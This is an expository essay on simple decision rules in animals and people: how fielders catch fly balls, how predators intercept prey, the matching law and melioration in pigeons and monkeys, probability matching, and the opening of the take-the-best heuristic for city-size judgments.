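The tangent rises more and more slowly and then falls if the ball will land in front of the fielder, and rises faster and faster if it will go over his head. He can therefore tell which way to run without knowing *v*, *T* or the launch angle. Once he is running, the tangent rises steadily if his speed will bring him to the landing point just as the ball arrives. Chapman suggested that fielders run so as to cancel any acceleration of the tangent, a rule now called optical acceleration cancellation.

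Real balls don't follow Chapman's parabola. By one estimate, air resistance shortens the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 percent. McLeod and Dienes explain why the rule still works. Since *tan α = y/x*, the distance to the ball is always

*x = y / tan α*.

As the ball drops to catching height, *y* goes to zero. If the tangent, *y*/*x*, has been rising steadily, it stays positive and finite, so *x* must go to zero too. This holds for any shape of flight and any steady rate of rise, so a fielder who is fast enough can hold constant whatever rate he sees when he starts to run.

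### Which angle to control

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has described a simpler rule, often called the gaze heuristic. The fielder fixes his gaze on the ball, starts running and adjusts his speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. By the same argument, this brings *x* to zero, but the fielder may be unable to make the run it requires.

Suppose a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 meters per second stays up for 3 seconds and lands 6 meters in front of the fielder, who starts to run after half a second. The table shows how far behind the landing point he must be at each moment to follow each rule.

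| Time since launch | Constant gaze angle | Steadily rising tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m | 6 m |
| 1.0 s | 50 m | 5.3 m |
| 1.5 s | 71 m | 4.1 m |
| 2.0 s | 70 m | 2.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 46 m | 1.4 m |
| 3.0 s | 0 m | 0 m |

To keep his angle of gaze constant, as the gaze heuristic requires, the fielder would have to sprint backward at an impossible speed while the ball was rising and then race in again. If he moves so that the tangent of the angle rises steadily, he trots forward at no more than 2.8 meters per second. The gaze heuristic is more practical when the ball is already dropping steeply. For balls that land behind the fielder, it sends him past the landing point, and he has to come back.

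A fielder might run so that the angle of his gaze to the ball, rather than its tangent, rises at a steady rate, but he would then miss some balls hit over his head. An angle that grows by 25 degrees every second passes the vertical in less than four seconds, and by then the ball is behind him. In calculations published in 1993, Dienes and McLeod found that fielders using this rule ran back too slowly for balls that skilled fielders do catch. A steadily rising tangent avoids the problem because the tangent of 90 degrees is infinite, so the angle can keep growing without ever reaching the vertical.

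### How fielders run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers as a bowling machine 45 meters away fired about 50 balls at each of them. The balls landed up to about 10 meters in front of or behind the starting position. The fielders waited about half a second before running. On long runs they accelerated all the way, on medium runs they accelerated and then held their speed, and on short runs they sped up and then slowed down. But in all three cases, the acceleration of the tangent of their gaze's elevation angle stayed close to zero. In a random sample of 42 successful catches, it differed reliably from zero in only three.

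The fielders were still moving when they made the catch, except when they had only a meter or two to cover. In a second experiment, the machine fired some balls more steeply, so that they landed in about the same place but took about 4 seconds instead of 3. The fielder ran more slowly for these balls and again arrived at the same time as the ball. If he had known the landing point, he could have used the extra second to run there and wait. This suggests that he did not know where the ball would land, although McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that he may have known and not used that knowledge.

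Fielders seem to know some things they can't learn from the rule, such as whether a ball is catchable at all. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tried to extend the rule to cover this judgment and concluded that people make it in some other way.

### Balls hit to the side

Chapman's rule sets a fielder's speed but not his path, which matters when the ball is going to his left or right. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, proposed one rule for both. The fielder runs so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line against the background scenery. If *β* is the horizontal angle between the ball and home plate, where it was hit, the slope of that line is

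*tan α / tan β*,

and the fielder keeps this ratio constant. An image that curves downward means the ball will drop in front of him, and one that curves upward means it will go over his head. People are good at seeing whether a line is curved and poor at judging acceleration, so this rule may be easier to follow than Chapman's.

The evidence came from two experiments with two college students each. Of 28 running paths filmed from above, 71 percent curved significantly, as the rule predicts. Only 3 percent were the constant-speed runs that McBeath and colleagues took Chapman's rule to require, but that requirement was too strict, since a fielder can keep tan *α* rising steadily while changing speed. In 27 catches filmed from the fielder's shoulder, a straight line accounted for a median of 96 percent of the variation in the ball's optical path. But a steady rise also accounted for more than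 99 percent of the variation in tan *α*, so the fielders followed Chapman's rule at least as closely.

The straight-path rule gives no guidance for a ball hit directly at the fielder, because *β* is then zero. McBeath and colleagues treated these balls as a special case. They point out that outfielders find them harder to catch, and the fielders in their study moved back and forth more when chasing them.

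The alternative is to add a second rule to Chapman's, such as keeping the ball's bearing, its compass direction from the fielder, constant. Sailors treat a constant bearing as a warning, because an approaching ship whose bearing doesn't change is on a collision course.

### Testing the rules in virtual reality

On ordinary flights, fielders would run in similar ways whether they used optical acceleration cancellation, kept the ball's optical path straight, or predicted the landing point. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. A fielder who had predicted the landing point from the early flight should keep running toward it for a while. A fielder keeping the optical path straight should also change how he runs sideways, because that rule links the ball's vertical and horizontal angles. They found that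 people ran as optical acceleration cancellation predicts, and not as the other two strategies predict.

This is strong evidence against a prediction that the fielder makes once and then follows, but a fielder could also update the prediction continually. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) models such a fielder, who judges the ball's distance from its known and apparent size, and its upward speed from how fast it appears to climb. Doubling the upward speed and dividing by *g* gives the flight time. Under normal gravity, the model's runs are almost indistinguishable from those of a fielder who cancels optical acceleration, but the two should differ when gravity changes. If gravity is 10 percent stronger than on Earth and the fielder assumes it is normal, he overestimates the flight time by 10 percent and expects the ball to carry farther than it does.

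In one study, 11 people caught virtual soccer balls under normal gravity and gravity 10 percent weaker or stronger. Under stronger gravity, they moved away from the ball, as the predictive model implies, whereas following the optical rule should have brought them forward. Adding adjustable parameters to the optical model didn't remove the mismatch. The best fit came from a predictive model that weighted Earth's gravity at 19 percent and the simulated gravity at 81 percent.

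But the design may have encouraged prediction. Every ball landed 3 meters from the starting position after about 3.5 seconds, so nobody had to run. The ball also vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants were told to head for the landing point and press a button when the ball arrived. People can predict the motion of a hidden ball when they have to. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, found that people intercepting balls that had disappeared made errors consistent with built-in knowledge of gravity. A fielder sprinting after a ball in full view may not use the same method.

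### Balls that defeat the optical rules

Keeping the tangent rising steadily guarantees a catch only if the fielder can run fast enough, and a late start can make that impossible. In one miss that McLeod and Dienes filmed, the fielder started too slowly for a ball landing about 6 meters behind him. The tangent kept accelerating, so he kept speeding up, but the ball went just over his hand.

The rule also requires the ball to be moving horizontally toward the fielder. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes very high hits whose paths loop or form a cusp near the top, so the ball may briefly not be approaching. Even professionals sometimes chase these seemingly easy balls awkwardly. According to Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), fielders keep canceling optical acceleration during such pop-ups, which would explain the awkwardness.

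A fielder can catch some fly balls only by turning his back on them and running, because people run faster forward than backward. Physicist Peter Brancazio observed that the best outfielders can run to the landing point this way, then turn and wait for the ball. A rule that requires watching the ball continuously cannot produce such a catch.

### The rule as an optimal policy

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, asked what an ideal catcher with human limitations would do. Their simulated catcher sees the ball less accurately the farther it is from the center of his gaze, reacts late and runs more slowly backward than forward. He plans his run to minimize a combination of his final distance from the ball, his uncertainty about where things are and the energy he spends. At each step he plans the rest of the run, takes the first action,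 looks again and replans.

When the catcher started about 6 meters from the landing point of a 3-second flight, the best run had all the features that researchers had attributed to simple rules. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the bearing stayed within 5 degrees and the optical path was nearly straight. Watching the ball continuously was best because an unreliable model of the flight makes a forecast several seconds ahead little better than a guess. When the landing point was distant, the catcher instead turned away, sprinted and looked back later, and none of the rules described his run. Long reaction times and reliable forecasts also favored prediction over continuous watching. An outfielder's delay of about 0.2 seconds hardly matters in a 3-second flight, but a baseball catcher, who stands behind the batter, may have only a fraction of a second to act.

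Belousov and colleagues conclude that what looks like a rule of thumb "is actually the optimal solution" to the catching problem. They are right about the policy, at least for balls within easy reach, but a fielder could follow it either by planning and replanning or by only keeping the ball's image rising steadily. The simulation explains why the simple rule works so well and predicts where it should fail. It doesn't show that fielders compute the solution, and the researchers did not compare their simulated turns with recorded human runs.

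### Predators that chase and intercept

Predators face the same choice between reacting and predicting, although their prey can change course. Suppose a predator flies at 5 meters per second. An insect 4 meters away is crossing its path at right angles at 3 meters per second. If the predator always heads for the insect's present position, it catches the insect after 1.25 seconds. If it heads 37 degrees ahead of the insect, it catches it after 1 second, and the insect's bearing stays constant during the approach.

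The predator does not have to calculate the angle. Under proportional navigation, a rule that engineers also use to guide missiles, it turns at a rate proportional to how fast the line from itself to the target is rotating:

*turning rate = N × rotation rate of the line of sight*,

where *N* is a constant. The predator stops turning when the bearing stops changing, which puts it on a collision course. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, found that this rule explains the attacks of the robber fly *Holcocephala fusca* and the killer fly *Coenosia attenuata*. When they later put a large object in the robber fly's way, it swerved but often still reached the target. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target*, explained the swerve by adding a second simple rule, in which the fly turns away from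 an obstacle according to how fast its image expands.

Not every pursuer uses proportional navigation. Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020), in *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, found that it contributed almost nothing when male blowflies chased a dummy. The males steered to keep the target straight ahead horizontally and 23 degrees away from their heading vertically. Brighton and Taylor (2019) found that Harris's hawks chasing an erratically moving lure mix proportional navigation with steering straight at the target. This makes the chase less direct, but the hawk is less likely to overshoot when the prey swerves.

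*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) shows mathematically that no single rule is best, because the best course depends on whether the pursuer is penalized for being far from the target along the way. Without that penalty, the best course is straight to the predicted meeting point, but with it, the best course is closer to a chase.

Dragonflies catch 83 to 97 percent of the prey they attack, and biologists long explained this by a reactive rule that keeps the prey's image in a constant position on the eye. In 2015 Matteo Mischiati and colleagues concluded instead that dragonflies steer mostly by predicting both their own movements and the prey's, and use vision to correct for surprises. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, notes that the paths could fit proportional navigation about as well as many other rules, so a path's shape alone can't show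 which rule the dragonfly uses. The dragonfly appears to line its body up with the prey's direction of flight and keep the prey within a cone of about 50 degrees directly overhead, which reduces a three-dimensional chase to tracking in two dimensions. Prediction may therefore support a simple steering rule rather than replace it. *Strategies of dragonfly interception* (Chance 2019) adds that dragonflies hold a constant bearing only briefly before capture, and that a constant bearing is not always best against prey that can turn quickly.

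Prediction helps pursuers partly because nervous systems are slow, so both animals have moved by the time a pursuer responds to what it sees. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) found that the pursuits it analyzed best fit a model in which the predator forecasts its own motion and the prey's separately and combines the forecasts with continuous visual correction. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (2021), people chasing other people sometimes turned before they could have seen their opponent turn, and sometimes turned when the opponent did not, which a purely reactive pursuer would not do.

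## The matching law and probability matching

An animal that feeds in several places has to divide its time among them. Psychologists study this by giving an animal two ways to earn food and counting how often it uses each. Their best-known finding is the matching law, under which the share of behavior an animal gives to an option equals the share of its rewards that it obtains there. In many settings this is almost the best possible division, but in others the animal gets much less food than it could, and those cases are more informative about the mechanism.

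### Herrnstein's pigeons

In 1961 the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein put hungry pigeons in a box with a red key and a white key. A peck on either key sometimes gave the bird four seconds' access to grain. Each key ran on its own variable-interval schedule, under which food becomes available after an unpredictable time and stays available until the bird next pecks that key. Pecking faster therefore brings hardly any more food, and a key the bird has ignored for a while probably has food available.

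Herrnstein kept the combined supply at one reward every 1.5 minutes and varied how much came from each key. In one arrangement the intervals averaged 3 minutes on both keys. In another they averaged 1.8 minutes on one and 9 on the other, so that one key supplied five-sixths of the food. As Herrnstein reported in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*, the birds' share of pecks on a key never differed by more than about 8 percentage points from the share of rewards they got there. If *B₁* and *B₂* are the rates of pecking and *r₁* and *r₂* the rates of reward obtained, then

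*B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)*.

Matching depended on a rule that no peck could earn food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. When Herrnstein removed this delay, two pigeons that were getting about two-thirds of their food from one key gave it only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks. The first peck after a switch now often earned food, so the birds kept switching keys. Herrnstein suspected that moving the keys farther apart would work as well as the delay, and that a longer delay might lead the birds to give the richer key more than its share of pecks.

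Herrnstein also proposed a simple mechanism. If a bird pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food it gets there, the constant of proportionality cancels and matching follows without the bird ever comparing the keys. He acknowledged, however, that pigeons and rats with only one key or lever do not respond in proportion to the food.

Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, gave the equation in a form that covers imperfect matching:

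*log(B₁/B₂) = a log(r₁/r₂) + log k*.

The constant *k* measures bias, such as a preference for the left side regardless of reward. The exponent *a* measures sensitivity to the ratio of rewards. When both equal 1, the equation reduces to Herrnstein's. If one option supplies four times as many rewards as the other, an unbiased animal with a sensitivity of 1 gives that option 80 percent of its behavior, and one with a sensitivity of 0.8 gives it 75 percent. The second pattern, called undermatching, is common. Rats pressing two levers clearly undermatched in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*. If we assume no bias, Herrnstein's two pigeons without the delay had sensitivities of about 0 and 0.35. The extra constants let the equation fit far more data, so a good fit is weaker evidence that animals match.

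### Average and marginal returns

An option's average return is the reward it has yielded per choice, and its marginal return is the extra reward that one more choice of it would bring. An animal that matches divides its choices in proportion to the rewards it gets from each option, which makes the average returns equal. An animal that maximizes its total reward has to equalize the marginal returns (unless it should ignore one option entirely), because otherwise it could gain by moving a choice from one option to the other. The marginal value theorem for leaving food patches uses the same idea.

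On Herrnstein's schedules, matching and maximizing coincide. Suppose that food arrives at random on a key whenever none is waiting, at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and that a bird pecks the key at random moments, *b* times per minute on average. Food takes 1/*λ* minutes on average to arrive, and the next peck comes on average 1/*b* minutes later, so the bird gets *λb/(λ + b)* rewards per minute, or *λ/(λ + b)* per peck. The marginal return, which is the derivative of the reward rate with respect to *b*, is *[λ/(λ + b)]²*, the square of the average return per peck. Matching makes the average returns on two keys equal, so it also makes their marginal returns equal, as maximizing requires.

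But moderate departures from the optimal split barely reduce the reward rate. With average intervals of 1.8 and 9 minutes, a bird that pecks 60 times a minute in this way gets 0.659 rewards per minute if it matches and 0.656, about half of 1 percent less, if it splits its pecks evenly. Such a small difference in food could hardly have taught Herrnstein's birds to match, and his experiment can't distinguish an animal that maximizes from one that only equalizes its average returns.

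Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, constructed a case that separates matching from maximizing. A person repeatedly chooses between A and B for occasional money. Each choice of A has a 3 percent chance of paying. On every trial, whatever the person chooses, there is a 2 percent chance that a reward becomes available at B, where it stays until the next choice of B. The chance that B will pay is therefore 2 percent if the person last chose it one trial ago, about 4 percent if two trials ago, and about 6 percent if three trials ago.

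The best policy is to choose A twelve times, then B once, and repeat, which earns 4.55 rewards per 100 trials. Each choice of B then has a 23 percent chance of reward. Someone who always picks the option with the better chance at that moment will alternate, because B's chance is below A's just after a choice of B and above it after one choice of A. Alternating earns 3.48 rewards per 100 trials. Matching requires A and B to have the same average chance of reward per choice. A's chance is always 3 percent, so a person who matches earns 3.00 rewards per 100 trials, the same as someone who always chooses A.

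Prelec compares matching to choosing lunch every day at a restaurant with two dishes, one always decent and the other wonderful if eaten rarely. A diner who orders the wonderful dish until it is no better than the decent one has matched, but has eaten it too often for it to stay wonderful.

### Melioration

Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980 that matching results from a simpler process they called melioration. The animal shifts its behavior toward whichever option currently returns more per unit of effort, until the returns are equal. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, describe the process as short-sighted because it favors the higher local rate of reward and ignores how present choices affect later rewards.

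In Prelec's problem, if a person chooses B at random on a fixed share *s* of trials, each choice of B earns a reward with probability *0.02/(0.02 + 0.98s)*.

| Share of choices given to B | Return per choice of A | Return per choice of B | Rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 16.9% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 3.5 |
| 66% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.6 |

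A person who begins by choosing B 10 percent of the time, which is about the best share for a random chooser, earns more than five times as much from each choice of B as from each choice of A. Melioration therefore moves them toward B. B's return drops as they choose it more often, but it stays above A's until they reach 66 percent, where they stop. Someone who begins at 80 percent moves down to the same place. Total earnings fall steadily from 10 percent to 66 percent, although every shift is toward the option with the higher return per choice. At 66 percent, one more choice of B adds less than a thousandth of a reward on average and gives up three hundredths of a reward from A.

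### Experiments in which matching costs reward

*Melioration, matching, and maximization* (Vaughan, 1981) tested melioration against maximizing by letting each pigeon's recent division of time between two keys set the food rates on both keys for the next period. In the first condition, every theory predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5 and 25 percent of their time on the right key, and they did. In the second, melioration predicted that they would shift to between 75 and 87.5 percent, even though they would get less food overall there, and they did. When Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Melioration revisited*, most of their pigeons again followed the local changes in reward.

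The result shows that the birds were short-sighted, but not how far ahead they looked. *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure* (Silberberg and Ziriax, 1985) argued that pigeons in this procedure choose whichever key is more likely to give a reward at that moment, as a strict alternator does in Prelec's problem, instead of comparing average returns over a longer stretch. Melioration has also failed some tests of how preferences change over time. In *Choice in Transition* (1988), pigeons kept a stable preference after both keys stopped giving rewards. When each key rewarded pecks with a fixed probability, their preferences developed along a curve that a rival learning model predicted and melioration did not.

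Prelec describes an experiment in which birds could peck on an interval schedule or on a ratio schedule, which gives a reward with a fixed probability per peck. The researchers raised the interval schedule's supply from 90 to 120 and then to 240 rewards per hour. Two of the four birds had been giving a substantial share of their pecks to the ratio schedule. The total they collected went from 269 rewards per hour to 249 and then to 271, so they gained almost nothing from the 150 extra rewards per hour. They would have collected many of these if they had kept pecking as they did at the start. Instead they moved pecks to the interval schedule, where extra pecks bring few extra rewards, and lost rewards from the ratio schedule.

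Howard Rachlin and colleagues replied that these birds might be maximizing more than food. Ratio schedules leave less time for rest, so a bird that values rest could sensibly lean toward the interval schedule. Prelec answered that a bird maximizing any combination of food, rest and effort should care only about the total of each. Rest is worth the same whichever schedule supplied the last meal, so for any given amount of pecking, the bird should divide its pecks to get the most food. The maximizing account would work only if rest had a different value on each schedule. The bird's preferences would then change whenever the experimenter changed the schedule, and the theory could fit almost any result.

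Monkeys match even when uncollected rewards are not held for them and switching brings no delay. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands*, had two rhesus monkeys look at or reach for one of two targets for drops of water. One target gave larger drops on average, in a ratio of 3 to 1 or 1.5 to 1. The better target changed sides without warning after 7 to 17 trials, and the drops varied so much in size that the change was hard to notice. Within a few trials of each change, the monkeys settled at choosing the better target 60.0 and 61.6 percent of the time when the ratio was 1.5 to 1 (matching predicts 60 percent), and 73.5 and 71.9 percent when it was 3 to 1 (matching predicts 75 percent).

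An animal that knew which target was better should have chosen it every time. The monkeys didn't know, so for a fairer benchmark the researchers fitted a learning model in which a monkey values each target by its last three outcomes and then chooses by comparing the two values, with some randomness. The model reproduced the monkeys' choices well. The researchers then adjusted it to earn as much water as possible. On a scale where random choice scores 50 and perfect knowledge scores 100, the monkeys scored 59.4 and the adjusted model 68.6. The adjusted model chose the better target 67 and 86 percent of the time. The monkeys earned only about 5 percent less water than the adjusted model.

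Most of the difference came from how sharply the model compared the two values. A small difference in value made the adjusted model choose one side almost every time, while the monkeys' choices stayed partly random. Kubanek and Snyder attribute this to noise in the neurons that represent value. In their simulations, a comparison as sharp as the monkeys' needed at least 77 independent neurons, and one as sharp as the adjusted model's needed at least 6,651. They say that the number of neurons grows exponentially with sharpness, but their results form a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which indicates a power law. A comparison nine times as sharp took about 86 times as many neurons, so the number grows roughly as the square of the sharpness. A monkey's brain has far more than 6,651 neurons, so the explanation depends on real neurons being much less independent than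 the simulated ones. It also doesn't explain why the noise should put both monkeys so close to exact matching.

Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, applied the idea to people. Many choices that people regret are spread over time, such as how often to exercise, how much to save and how many lottery tickets to buy. No single choice matters much, but each one slightly changes what later choices are worth. Herrnstein and Prelec argued that people who meliorate will predictably end up with a mix that is worse by their own preferences. Herrnstein et al. (1993) then tested paid volunteers with six procedures to look for conditions under which people maximize instead. People in these experiments have to discover from experience that their choices affect later rewards, and Sims and colleagues argue that when this is hard to learn, even a rational learner may take the local gain.

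### Learning rules that settle at matching

An animal can match without representing the matching law or even the average return of each option. Seung (2004), in *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum*, analyzes a learner whose only memory is its current tendency to choose A. Let *p* be the probability of choosing A, *x* be 1 if the learner has just chosen A and 0 if it has chosen B, and *h* be the reward it received. After each trial the learner changes the logarithm of its odds of choosing A by

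*η h (x − p)*,

where *η* is a small constant that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose the learner chooses A 80 percent of the time and *η* is 0.1. A reward of size 1 for choosing A raises the log odds by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The same reward for choosing B lowers them by 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. An unrewarded choice changes nothing. The tendency therefore holds steady only if A brings in four times as many rewards as B, the same ratio as the learner's choices.

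In general, the average of *h(x − p)* is the covariance between reward and choice, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Learning stops when the covariance is zero, meaning that the average reward is the same whichever option the learner picks, which is the condition for matching. In 2006 Yonatan Loewenstein and Seung extended the argument to the brain. If the connections between neurons change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, and the neurons' fluctuations influence what the animal chooses, then matching is the usual result, whatever the other details of the circuit. This could explain why species as different as pigeons and monkeys match, but it doesn't show that their brains learn this way, because many other rules also lead to matching.

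Seung also explains that the simple learner relates each reward only to the choice immediately before it, so it can't detect that choosing B now in Prelec's problem makes B less likely to be rewarded on the next few trials. If the learner instead relates each reward to a running record of its recent choices, it begins to register this delayed effect, and with a long enough record it comes close to maximizing. But a longer record also credits more irrelevant choices for each reward, which makes learning slower and more erratic. Matching might therefore be a reasonable compromise for an animal whose surroundings change before it could learn anything better, though Seung proposes this as theory and doesn't test it on animals.

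A recent preprint and a conference poster suggest that methods of dividing choices that need little computation can perform well. *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports simulations in which matching achieved a high or nearly optimal gain across a wide range of choices after evaluating the options only once. In *A global learning rate allows rapid emergence of near-optimal foraging*, Grima, Guo and colleagues (2025) let thirsty, untrained mice sample freely from six water sources that refilled at different fixed intervals. The mice soon foraged near-optimally, which the researchers attribute to a single learning rate that applies across all the options.

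### When refilling rewards make matching optimal

Outside the laboratory, food that an animal has eaten often grows back or drifts in again, so an option yields less per visit the more often the animal visits. The 2025 preprint *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* shows that these diminishing returns, often given as the reason matching is optimal, do not guarantee that it is. It calculates how often visits are rewarded under different refill processes for a forager that samples each option at a fixed rate. If all the options refill by the same kind of process, the best policy is matching in a wide range of environments, even when some options refill much faster than others. If the kinds of process differ, the best policy can depart from matching in either direction.

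Suppose that food reappears at random times at one site, as on Herrnstein's keys, and at regular intervals at another, that neither site holds more than one item, and that a forager visits each at random moments. At the random site, the marginal return is the square of the average return, as before. At the regular site, with *b* visits per minute and *τ* minutes between refills, the average return per visit is *(1 − e^(−bτ))/(bτ)* and the marginal return is *e^(−bτ)*. When the marginal return is 25 percent at both sites, a visit yields food 50 percent of the time at the random site and 54 percent at the regular one. The regular site has the higher average for any marginal return between 0 and 1, so a forager with the best policy will always get more food per visit there, however fast either site refills.

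Whether this looks like undermatching or overmatching depends on which site supplies more food. If both sites refill about once a minute, the best forager in this example gets 60 percent of its food from the regular site and makes 58 percent of its visits there, which is slight undermatching. If the random site refills four times as fast, it supplies 73 percent of the food and gets 74 percent of the visits, which is slight overmatching. An experimenter might attribute either pattern to the animal's imperfect sensitivity, even though the animal was foraging optimally.

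Exact matching loses very little food here, under 0.2 percent when both sites refill once a minute. The preprint also identifies environments in which matching performs substantially worse than the optimum, and finds that fluctuations in the refill rates can widen the gap. Those environments are the ones in which to test whether animals track average returns or something closer to the optimum.

### Probability matching

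Houston, Trimmer and McNamara (2021), in *Matching Behaviours and Rewards*, distinguish the matching law from probability matching, which sounds similar but nearly contradicts it. In a typical experiment, a person guesses over and over which of two lights will come on. The left light comes on 70 percent of the time, at random, and the right light 30 percent. Someone who always guesses left is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70 percent of trials, and they are right on

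*0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58*,

or 58 percent of them.

These people violate the matching law. They guess left on 70 percent of trials but get 84 percent of their rewards from those guesses (0.49 of 0.58 correct guesses per trial). Guessing left is correct 70 percent of the time and guessing right 30 percent, however often they make each guess, so melioration would lead them to guess left every time. Probability matching therefore needs an explanation other than melioration.

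People may match because they are looking for a pattern. If the sequence had a hidden order, a person who found it could be correct every time, while someone who always guessed left could not. Any rule that fits the sequence so far will predict the right-hand side on about 30 percent of trials, so people looking for a pattern will guess that side about as often. In 2004 George Wolford and colleagues found that people moved closer to always guessing the more likely event when a second task occupied their working memory, as one would expect if matching takes mental effort. In 2008 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler gave people a random sequence and then, without announcing the change, one that contained a pattern. Those who had matched during the random sequence were more likely to find the pattern.

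Searching for a pattern can be worthwhile. It loses 12 correct guesses per 100 trials compared with always guessing left, while finding a pattern gains 30 per 100. In a task of 1,000 trials, someone who searches for the first 100 and then, if nothing turns up, always guesses left will do better on average than someone who guesses left throughout if the chance of finding a pattern is above about 4 percent. This doesn't justify continuing to match for hundreds of trials after the search has failed.

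Derek Koehler and Greta James answered Gaissmaier and Schooler in 2009 with experiments in which people could not identify or exploit any pattern. Many still matched, even for real money. When the researchers described the strategy of always choosing the likelier outcome, many of the matchers rated it as better than their own. This suggests that matching was their intuitive first answer and that the better strategy had not occurred to them. David Shanks and colleagues had reported in 2002 that most people learned to choose the likelier option nearly all the time when they had large payoffs, regular feedback and long training. Some matchers probably are looking for patterns, since Koehler and James's results don't explain why matchers should be better at finding them. But the search can't be the whole cause if matching persists where there is no pattern to find.

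### Matching among competitors

Guessing lights is a solitary task, but always picking the likelier option works less well when everyone else does it too. In 1969 the ecologists Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas proposed that foragers who know what each site offers and can move freely between sites should spread out until none could do better by moving. Ecologists call this arrangement the ideal free distribution.

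Suppose food arrives at two sites at rates *F₁* and *F₂*, and the *n₁* and *n₂* foragers at each share it equally. Nobody gains by moving when *F₁/n₁ = F₂/n₂*, which means that

*n₁/n₂ = F₁/F₂*.

Geoff Parker stated in the 1970s that foragers distribute themselves in proportion to the food. If a pond has 30 ducks and one end gets twice as much bread as the other, 20 ducks should be at that end and 10 at the other, so that each duck gets the same amount. No duck has to know the ratio. If each one moves toward whichever end is currently feeding it better, the flock will reach this distribution. In this case, melioration leads to a point where no duck can get more bread by switching ends.

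Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, derive the same kind of result for a race. Several searchers start at a junction of roads, and a treasure lies at the end of one road. They all see the same signpost, which points down the right road with probability *p*. The first to arrive share the treasure equally. A lone searcher with one attempt should follow the signpost, but searchers in a crowd who follow it must share any treasure they find with everyone else who did.

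With a large number *n* of searchers, suppose that the others follow the signpost with probability *q* and one searcher follows it with probability *r*. That searcher's expected share is about

*(1/n) [pr/q + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(1 − q)]*.

If the signpost is right 70 percent of the time and the others follow it 90 percent of the time, following it is worth 0.78/*n* (0.7/0.9) and ignoring it is worth 3/*n* (0.3/0.1), because few searchers would be there to share the prize. If the others follow it only half the time, following is worth 1.4/*n* and ignoring it 0.6/*n*. The two are worth the same only when the others follow it 70 percent of the time, so probability matching is the one stable policy. In smaller groups, searchers should follow the signpost slightly more often than it is right. With five searchers and four roads, the stable policy is to follow the signpost 53 percent of the time if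 it is right half the time, and 78 percent of the time if it is right three-quarters of the time.

The argument applies more to how a group should divide than to how individuals should behave. When the others match, one searcher does equally well with any policy, including always following the signpost. A group in which 70 percent always follow it and 30 percent never do therefore does as well as one in which everyone matches. The equilibrium alone doesn't imply that competition favored animals that match individually, or that people carry the habit into a laboratory where they have no competitors, though both are possible.

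Groups of animals come close to the ideal free distribution but don't quite reach it. In 1982 David Harper had two people throw bread to ducks on a pond in Cambridge, and the flock soon divided roughly in proportion to the supply. When Martin Kennedy and Russell Gray reviewed the experiments in 1993, they found that animals typically undermatched, meaning that too few went to the better site for the food it offered. This would happen if animals couldn't detect small differences in food, lost time or energy by travelling, or met stronger rivals at the better site, so we can't tell from the distribution alone which rule the individuals follow.

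## Judging from a few cues: take-the-best and related heuristics

Someone guessing which light will come on next finds out immediately whether they were right, but many judgments come without such feedback. A doctor deciding which of two patients is in more danger, or a traveler guessing which of two towns is bigger, has to rely on cues, which are facts that are easier to find out and tend to correlate with the answer.

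Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied such judgments by asking which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, which make 3,403 pairs. For each city they recorded nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether it had a soccer team in the top league and whether it was a state capital.

### Three rules for choosing

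Take-the-best has a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. The person looks up one cue at a time for both cities, in order of validity. The search stops at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that one city has the feature and the other does not. The person then chooses the city with the feature, whatever the remaining cues would indicate. If no cue discriminates, the person guesses.

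A cue's validity is the share of correct inferences among the cases in which it discriminates. If the city with the feature is the larger one in *R* pairs and the smaller one in *W* pairs, the validity is

*v = R / (R + W)*.

The soccer cue had a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital had a validity of 1 but discriminated in only 2 percent of pairs, while having a university had a validity of 0.71 and discriminated in 51 percent. Take-the-best therefore often has to go past the most valid cues to reach one that discriminates.

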